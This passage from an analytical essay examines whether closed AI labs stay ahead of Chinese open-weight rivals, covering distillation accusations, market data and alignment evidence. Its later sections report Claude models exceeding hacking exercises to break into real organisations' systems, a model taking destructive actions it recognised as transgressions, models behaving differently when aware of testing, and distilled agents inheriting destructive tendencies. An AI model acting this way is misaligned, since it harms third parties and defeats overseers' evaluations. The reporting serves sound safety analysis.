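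The US government made the strongest accusations. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. They called it the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

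Some details in their account are hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3 released under the same names. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, among the models that Moonshot used.

They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher, because the release dates are too close. The releases were 37 days apart, and for about half of that time nobody could use Fable 5 because of the shutdown described earlier. Given how quickly MiniMax switched teachers, Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 outputs in a late round of fine-tuning, but they can hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

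The Reuters review of November 2026 does not depend on unpublished evidence. Its reporters worked from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for small Qwen models. Government documents encouraged distillation in general, as a way to bring cheap AI to factories, but did not tell companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that distillation is common, but it does not show how much the practice contributed to the leading Chinese models.

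Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. In talks in Chengdu in July, they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The Ministry of Commerce soon publicly answered the accusations about Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the United States had no evidence, that Chinese and American models were released too close together for copying to explain the Chinese ones, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. After the agencies' September advisory, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

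The charge of a double standard has some merit. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Western labs that use Chinese models as teachers, but those labs can download weights that the Chinese developers publish, while the accused companies allegedly used false accounts. The charge is stronger when it concerns how American labs got their own training data, because authors and media organisations are suing several of them for training on their work without permission.

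### Whether a copier can overtake

In Gan's model, a follower cannot overtake the leader by borrowing alone. That is true of a student model trained only on one teacher's outputs, but few student models are trained that way.

A student model can learn from several teachers with different strengths and outperform each of them overall. Suppose one model scores 90 in programming and 70 in mathematics, and another the reverse, so both average 80. A student that scores five points below the better teacher in each subject averages 85, although it leads in neither. The agencies' advisory lists Claude, GPT and Gemini models among the teachers of a single company, which is some evidence that Chinese developers work this way.

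Further training can also make a student better than its teacher. For a time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is not limited by what the teacher knew, but it takes a lot of compute, and the followers have less of it. Distillation may therefore bring them close to the leader without helping much to close the remaining gap.

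Open-weight models can also serve as teachers. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers who build fully open models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers. A developer who has the teacher's weights can use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. As open-weight models improve, followers depend less on Claude or GPT and can make more of their progress by distilling one another's models.

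Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, fears a slower kind of overtaking. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), he suggested that China might deliberately stay six to twelve months behind at 5 to 10% of the cost, then spend the savings if the American market falters. China would still need enough chips to spend the money on. But Ho also thinks that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leading models later, with a new method or more compute. So a developer that has used distillation to get close can still overtake its rival, and needs a smaller breakthrough to do so.

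### Whether alignment passes to the student

Anthropic warned in its February account that models built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is clearly true of filters, monitoring and account bans, which are separate from the model and stay with its provider. The new model could in principle learn refusals from the teacher's answers, but a developer that asks only for computer code will collect few of them. Alignment is harder to judge, since a teacher's general tendencies might show in everything it writes.

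Tang and Yen (2026) tested this in *Imprinting* with two versions of Qwen3-32B. They trained one to accept a risk of harm to people when this helped it reach its goal, and the other to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal, and trained smaller models on them, including two from other companies.

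The students picked up their teachers' caution or recklessness. In tests where the model had to choose between completing its task and avoiding a stated risk of human harm, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided harm 59% of the time, and the student of the reckless teacher 31%. For IBM's Granite model, the figures were 52% and 28%. At about 2% of the tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold", the two teachers would have written something different from each other. Leaving those tokens out of the training reduced the difference between the students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Later training towards caution made the students safer, but the reckless teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the unmodified teacher's.

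The effect was weaker with a teacher from Mistral, and almost absent in one pair. The students showed no consistent pattern on tests of refusing harmful requests. The cautious teacher's students also became more hesitant when only property was at risk, so they had not simply learned better judgement.

Unsafe behavior can pass in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers removed unsafe examples from the records of a teacher model that tended to delete things, then trained a student model on the rest. The student's rate of destructive actions rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another, although results varied a lot between training runs. The student mostly followed explicit prohibitions and acted unsafely when instructions were ambiguous.

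Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) discusses a related effect, in which a model picked up a preference for cats by training on number sequences generated by a model with that preference. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If the same applied to other traits, they might transfer less readily when all of a model's weights are trained.

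Other experiments found that only part of a teacher's safe behavior survives distillation. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher wrote toxic replies to harmless prompts about as often as ordinary models did, 20% against 18%. They stereotyped people twice as often but leaked private information less. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that learned safety during its first stage of training. After later fine-tuning, its students kept more of that safety than models with ordinary safety training did, but less than the teacher did. Heavily harmful fine-tuning erased the students' advantage. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a more capable teacher does not always produce a safer student.

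This evidence slightly weakens the comparison in the lead argument's fourth premise. A developer that copies a well-aligned model may inherit some of its alignment, so the leader's alignment work could make its rivals' models safer too. The developer would also copy any hidden faults, which matters if many models share a teacher. Most of the students studied were small, and months of reinforcement learning might overwrite what a frontier student had inherited. Developers are unlikely to discover by accident whether a student has inherited alignment or faults, because the usual evaluations of distillation measure whether abilities have transferred and ignore safety, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes.

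### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

OpenAI bans whole networks of suspected distillers' accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元. This makes it harder for distillers to continue from another account, but an innocent customer linked to a network could also lose access. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

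Labs also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI shows customers only a summary, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning reduces what a copier gains, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learn something useful from summaries. Honest users lose a way to check how the model reached an answer, and researchers lose material they had used in their work.

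Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction. Claude's service returns the model's reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Some distillers altered the earlier conversation to extract the reasoning, so the service now rejects requests if the preceding messages, tools or instructions have changed. The rule applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

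Some legitimate software makes these same changes, for instance to shorten a long conversation or add a tool partway through. Its developers have to adapt it or let the service discard the reasoning. Discarding it can use many more tokens, which costs more. Anthropic offers alternatives for the most common cases, and people who use Anthropic's own applications don't need to change anything.

A lab could instead make its outputs less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that student models learned less from it, while the answers stayed correct. Rewriting could also add a watermark that was later detectable in the student, with almost no false alarms. A watermark has very little effect on users and would give outsiders evidence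 that recent accusations lack, though only after the copying has happened.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic tried something similar in June by making Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier models without telling users. After an outcry, it apologised and made the limits visible (Willison, 2026), but kept them in place.

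The surest protection against distillation is to withhold the best models from general sale. But this also makes other customers wait for them and reduces the income that pays for the lab's next model. Lambert doubts that any leading lab would stop selling model access for use in other companies' software, because those sales are too large a part of the business.

Congress is considering a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), that would have the government identify foreign organisations that extract abilities from closed American models without authorisation. It would also provide for a public list and sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. As introduced, it counts training in breach of a provider's terms as an attack, so each company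 would largely decide what the law covers. It also treats any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern", which could include a European academic running a small experiment.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argued in July that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably not enough, but that the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A second bill, announced in October, would have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack and then write voluntary guidance. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Even under strict enforcement, Chinese developers could still learn from one another's published weights.

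## Whether the most capable models also become the most used

The lead argument's third premise is that a lasting margin lets the closed labs' models dominate. Dominating could mean having the best model at each date, doing most of the world's AI work, or having enough power to contain other AI systems. Sales and usage figures are relevant to the first two meanings but are weak evidence for the third, because a company could have nearly all the customers and still be unable to contain other systems.

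Closed labs have had the best model almost continuously since 2023, but no single company has kept the lead. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. The most used model usually held that position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. Turnover is also fast at Vercel, a software company that runs a similar service, where 81% of traffic in July 2026 went to models it had not offered six months earlier (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). If the leading model shapes events, then several companies have to align their models well, because nobody knows which of them will be ahead when it matters most.

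### Who does the work

OpenRouter publishes its figures, which makes it convenient for checking whether usage has shifted. The estimates below come from Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The "top four" are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, counting only their closed models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the top four (trillion tokens) | Top four's share |
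|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The top four's share hardly changed for a year, then fell by almost two thirds in six months even though their traffic nearly tripled. Other models therefore grew mostly through new work, and most of that work went to open-weight models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

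Routers like this one show only a small part of the market. They miss companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, people who use chat applications, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Router customers can also switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do.

The missing open-weight traffic is also large. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in November just for models that its customers had customised. All of OpenRouter handled about 8 trillion a day in July. Amazon and Microsoft also rent out open-weight models, but Lambert has not seen them publish separate figures.

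Surveys can miss how much each developer uses a model. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData in 2026 and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. A survey like this counts a developer who tries Llama once a month the same as one who runs a whole business on Claude. The difference seems to matter, because in Demirer and colleagues' data, most firms that used several models gave more than 90% of their work to one. Developers in Mozilla's survey also took open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Their most common complaints were about infrastructure costs (27%) and security or compliance (26%), while 17% found the models not good enough.

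Download counts are the hardest measure of use to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 announcement that its Llama models had reached nearly 350 million downloads. But an automated test may download the same file thousands of times, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single download. Download counts also can't be used to compare open models with closed ones, which users can't download.

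### Prices for equal ability

Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue, whose work MIT Sloan summarised, found a similar difference in OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Open-weight models had roughly 90% of the performance of closed models but cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86. Yet closed models handled around 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue, ITPro reported. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save some $25 billion a year by switching to open-weight models where these would meet their needs.

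The discount on open-weight models is smaller among the most capable ones. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi also used more tokens than most models to reach an answer, so Taboga compared the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than Fable 5, but was less than half as fast as either. GLM-5.2, which scored several points lower on the index, cost less than a third as much as Kimi.

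A more capable model can therefore command a high price only for a limited time. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of the performance that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by the end of 2025. Companies use some of these savings to buy better models. The later journal version of the study, as quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Most use was still well below the frontier, and even the model at the 90th percentile of tokens scored well short of the top. Programmers chose models close to the best, while people who wanted role-play or translation used much weaker ones.

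### Who gets the money

The closed labs earn far more than anyone who sells open-weight models. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion at the end of November. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June.

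These figures understate the importance of open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights usually pays the developer nothing. Some developers do seek a share through newer licences. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that hosts of Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million. But open-weight revenue would be small even if it included all the hosts' income, because prices are low. At the 2025 average price of $0.23 per million tokens, Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $3.4 billion a year, or 4% of Anthropic's revenue, though customised models may well cost more than that average.

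Little of the closed labs' business goes through OpenRouter. At the same price of $1.86 per million tokens, the top four's traffic there in July was worth about $1.3 billion a year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculated that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were then taking in roughly $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. So although the top four's share on OpenRouter fell from 62% to 23%, OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of their business.

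Vercel's reports cover both tokens and spending. The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). June's token and spending shares come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
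|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | over 60% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight, and it values every request at list price, ignoring discounts. DeepSeek also raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in mid-August, so part of that month's growth in spending may reflect higher prices.

Whether closed models do most of the world's AI work therefore depends on how one measures work. Open-weight models already process most of the tokens on both routers, but customers spend most of their money on closed ones. In coding, for instance, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of Vercel's tokens in July, while Anthropic took more than 80% of the spending. Spending is probably the better guide to which models do the work that customers find hardest or most valuable. But a cheap model that answers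 millions of customers' questions also has some influence on events, so its alignment matters too.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

In 2025 low prices did little to draw customers away from closed models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that even drastic price differences shifted demand only partly. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily price changes among hosts serving the same model and estimated that a 1% price cut brought slightly more than 1% more tokens. That estimate shows how readily customers change hosts in the short run, but not how readily they would replace Claude with DeepSeek. New models also rarely took customers from rival developers. Each new Claude Sonnet, for example, drew its users mainly from earlier Sonnets.

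Better models seem to have contributed more than lower prices to the growth in open-weight spending in 2026. More than 90% of the July increase on Vercel's service went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Both companies had built these models for long tasks with tools, which had mostly been done with closed labs' models.

Taboga offers another explanation for the closed labs' strength. Customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also want the software that lets a model use tools, access to search, enough computing power to answer quickly, and a company they can hold to a contract. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of Kimi K3's launch because it could not serve them all. Customers who have built their own tools around one model also face switching costs.

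Vercel's data are a partial test of whether customers stay with a model because switching is difficult. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, but they still gave Anthropic about two thirds of their spending, so the difficulty of switching cannot fully explain their choice. Some companies have left Anthropic, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

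Open-weight models can also weaken the closed labs without taking their customers. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) argues that they limit what everyone else can charge, even with a small market share. If so, the closed labs could stay ahead in sales but earn less from each sale, and have less to spend on the next model. OpenAI's revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, about 20% below what the company had hoped for. However, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) attributes this mainly to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, not to cheaper competitors.

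### What investors expected

Share prices might show who investors expect to profit. Taboga compared market movements in the days around two Chinese model releases, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5% both times, but the losses were spread differently across companies. Nvidia lost 17.0% after R1 and 4.6% after Kimi K3. Z.ai and MiniMax, which were not yet listed in January 2025, lost 35.1% and 17.1% after Kimi K3. Contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%.

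Taboga thinks R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, because DeepSeek reported such low costs. Kimi K3 was priced close to frontier models and came with no such claim, so it was mainly bad news for companies that sold little besides similar models. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

This fits the idea that open-weight competition threatens closed labs less than it threatens other open-weight developers, but two episodes cannot establish it. Both occurred during an earnings season. Kimi K3 came out as the war with Iran flared up again and when investors were already marking down chip companies. The contracts on Anthropic and OpenAI traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers can move the price. Taboga does not try to separate the effect of the releases from these other factors.

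Björkegren's study covers more releases but uses a less direct measure. It follows interest rates on American government bonds for 15 trading days before and after each of 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a closed release and rose by about as much around an open-weight one. The difference did not depend on how good the model was, how far it was from the frontier, or whether its developer was Chinese.

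So investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. For example, they may think that open weights spread the gains more widely, or that companies will borrow to build their own systems around open models. Björkegren does not choose between such explanations and warns that release dates may coincide with other news. In some tests, the rise around open-weight releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend. The result does not show which kind of model investors expect to be used more.

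### The cost of a failure

Whether a slightly better model is worth its price depends mostly on what happens when it fails. In an invented example, a cheap model costs $0.50 per task and fails 10% of the time, while an expensive one costs $4 and fails 5% of the time. This is about the price ratio that Nagle and Yue found. The expected cost of a task is the price plus the chance of failure times the loss a failure causes.

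| Loss from one failure | Expected cost, cheap model | Expected cost, expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (a customer message goes to the wrong department) | $1.00 | $4.25 |
| $70 (a programmer spends an hour on a bug) | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| $1,000 (a company loses an order) | $100.50 | $54.00 |
| $100,000 (a thief gets into a database) | $10,000.50 | $5,004.00 |

The two models cost the same when the loss is $3.50 / 0.05, or $70. The cheaper model is the better choice only when the loss is smaller than that. One investor said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Even if that is right, the remaining 5% could include most of the queries where a mistake would be expensive.

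Checking the work can change the result. If a test costs $0.50 and catches every failure, the user can run the cheap model until it succeeds, at an average cost of $1.11, compared with $4.74 for the expensive model. The cheap model then costs less, however much an undetected failure would cost. This works less well if the cheap model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

Long tasks favour the better model again. Suppose a task is *n* times as long as the one above, and any mistake spoils it but shows only at the end. The cheap model then succeeds with probability 0.9^*n* and the expensive one with probability 0.95^*n*. Leaving out the cost of the test, the expensive model is cheaper per success once (0.95 / 0.9)^*n* exceeds 8, which first happens at *n* = 39. A user who can divide the job and check each part avoids this problem, which is one reason better software around a weak model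 can substitute for a stronger model.

When people use models to compete, how good a model they need depends on what their opponents use. A bank whose model finds 95% of the flaws in its software is still vulnerable if a thief's model finds the other 5%. Once some attackers have a better model, every defender has a reason to buy one at least as good, so a small lead in capability can win nearly all the customers. Rival bidders, traders and lawyers face similar pressure. This pressure doesn't have to make one seller dominant, because buyers can choose between two labs whose models are about equally good.

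Customers seem to give up the top model when a cheaper one is good enough. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, at about half Fable 5's price per token, nine out of ten teams that had been using Fable 5 on Vercel's service used it less. Fable's share of all spending there fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. More of those teams moved to Opus 5 than to any other model, so Anthropic kept much of the business that its best model lost. A closed lab can therefore dominate the market with models that are some way behind its strongest.

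### Government pressure on the use of Chinese models

Some governments have tried to influence which models people use. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. In the United States, the No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from foreign adversaries, with some exceptions, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. The U.S. government also debated a general ban on Chinese open-weight models that summer and decided against it.

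In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House's science and technology office had discussed a milder measure, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing as much as a restriction would. It was unclear how much support the plan had. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said that most of its AI is American and that it runs the few Chinese models it uses through approved American providers. Two congressional committees have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese AI. A federal website has also used an Alibaba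 model to help people search proposed regulations.

Sanctions would be harsher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose them on Chinese developers found guilty of stealing American technology through distillation, but it had not done so by late November. The government could also pressure hosting companies. If American hosts became legally liable for the Chinese models they run, many would probably drop them, and customers like Airbnb would have to switch. It would be harder to reach companies that run the weights on their own infrastructure, as Thomson Reuters does with a version of Qwen it retrained.

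Critics suspect that such measures protect American AI companies from cheaper competitors. Taboga warns that broad bans would deny Western companies inexpensive models and reduce competitive pressure on domestic suppliers, and recommends treating a Chinese online service differently from Chinese weights run on a trusted local server. A customer's data may go to China through the online service but need not when the weights run locally, though John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says that some risks remain even then. A disclosure rule that ignored this difference would be hard to defend as a way to protect data.

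American developers of open-weight models would gain along with the closed labs. AsiaOne lists Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI as such developers, and Amazon joined them in December with Ergo. Many customers who left Qwen or Kimi after choosing them for their price would presumably try these American models first. The disclosure plan would apply only to American companies, so it could raise the closed labs' share of the American market without much effect on who does AI work elsewhere.

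## Whether closed models are better aligned than open-weight ones

Closed labs receive most of what customers spend on AI, so their models probably do much of the work where mistakes have serious consequences. The lead argument's fourth premise is that these models are aligned, and better aligned than the followers' models. There is some evidence that they are better aligned, although the advantage seems to belong to Anthropic and OpenAI more than to closed labs in general. Nobody has established that they are aligned, and in several tests Claude models have broken into real organisations' computers.

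### What tests of the leading models found

A lab that releases a major model usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests that its staff and invited outsiders ran. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than other developers' models. But Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

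The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour with real victims when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to Fable 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate in office work is presumably much lower, because a hacking exercise invites aggressive behaviour.

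Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic missed one of the four in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of 481 million found nothing else as serious, which suggests such failures are rare.

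By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", because recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. After an incident involving the hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still received flags. OpenAI shelved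 the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. Labs look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and Astra writes less of it. This makes it harder for OpenAI to check Astra's test results, which are better than Sol's. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called this written reasoning a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and said that it has no good substitute at present.

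### Why good results do not settle the matter

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. The same applies to dangerous tendencies. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's results much less informative, according to Transformer.

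Anthropic tries to measure this awareness by having an investigator review each test transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

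The missing estimate could matter a little or a great deal. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the 43% of cases where awareness influenced it. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in those cases as often as in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 / 0.57). If it would have misbehaved in all of them, its true rate is at least 43%, however low the measured rate. The second case is very unlikely, but readers cannot rule it out from the published score alone.

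A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. If it believes it is in a simulation, it has less reason to worry about the systems it attacks, and the four Claude incidents happened under instructions that encouraged this belief. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as though the consequences may be real.

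Even without such awareness, a model that never fails in testing can still fail in use. If it has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials that is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a model doing a million tasks a day. Readers need the number of trials to calculate this limit, and labs do not always publish it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card omits the number of questions in one of its tests for made-up answers.

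Tests also show what a model did more clearly than why it did it. When a model complies with a harmful request, Anthropic's researchers want to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead anyway. Better judgement would fix the first fault but might not fix the second.

Anthropic claims less than the fourth premise requires. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment running undetected through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong, since awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes, some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, and a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A favourable assessment of this year's models is only modest evidence about later, more powerful ones.

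### How harm can grow while failures become rarer

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview both as its best-aligned model by a significant margin and as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, explains that the risk is greater because more capable models can do more harm.

Fogelson and colleagues put this in a formula for expected harm,

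*H* = *εr*^*t*,

where *ε* is the share of tasks on which the model misbehaves, *t* is the time in years, and *r* is the factor by which the harm from one case grows each year. Suppose a lab halves *ε* every year while the harm per case triples. Starting from *ε*₀, expected harm after *t* years is *ε*₀ × (3/2)^*t*, so it grows by half each year. The table starts from an invented misbehaviour rate of 1% and sets harm at 1 in the first year.

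| Years from the start | Misbehaviour rate | Harm per case | Expected harm per task, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 27 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 243 | 7.6 |

A lab would have to cut the rate, *r*, to a third each year to keep expected harm constant. If people also doubled the number of tasks they gave the model each year, total harm would triple annually. No one has measured *r*, and a lab can lower it without improving alignment, for example by restricting which systems a model can reach or requiring a person to approve irreversible actions.

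If a closed model misbehaves half as often as an open-weight one but causes three times as much damage each time, its expected harm is 50% higher. Closed models could therefore be better aligned than open-weight ones and still be more dangerous.

### Closed and open-weight models on the same tests

The broadest comparison of alignment is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios designed to pressure them into behaving badly. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. About 80% of the scenarios concern honesty, manipulation, acceptance of human control and scheming. The rest mostly concern harmful requests and attempts to trick the model. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a pass.

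Closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open-weight ones. The results for individual models suggest that the developer matters more than whether the weights are public.

| Model | Weights | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | closed | 4.66 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | closed | 4.53 | 87.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | closed | 4.28 | 79.2% |
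| Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) | closed | 4.00 | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | 3.82 | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | open | 3.81 | 66.6% |
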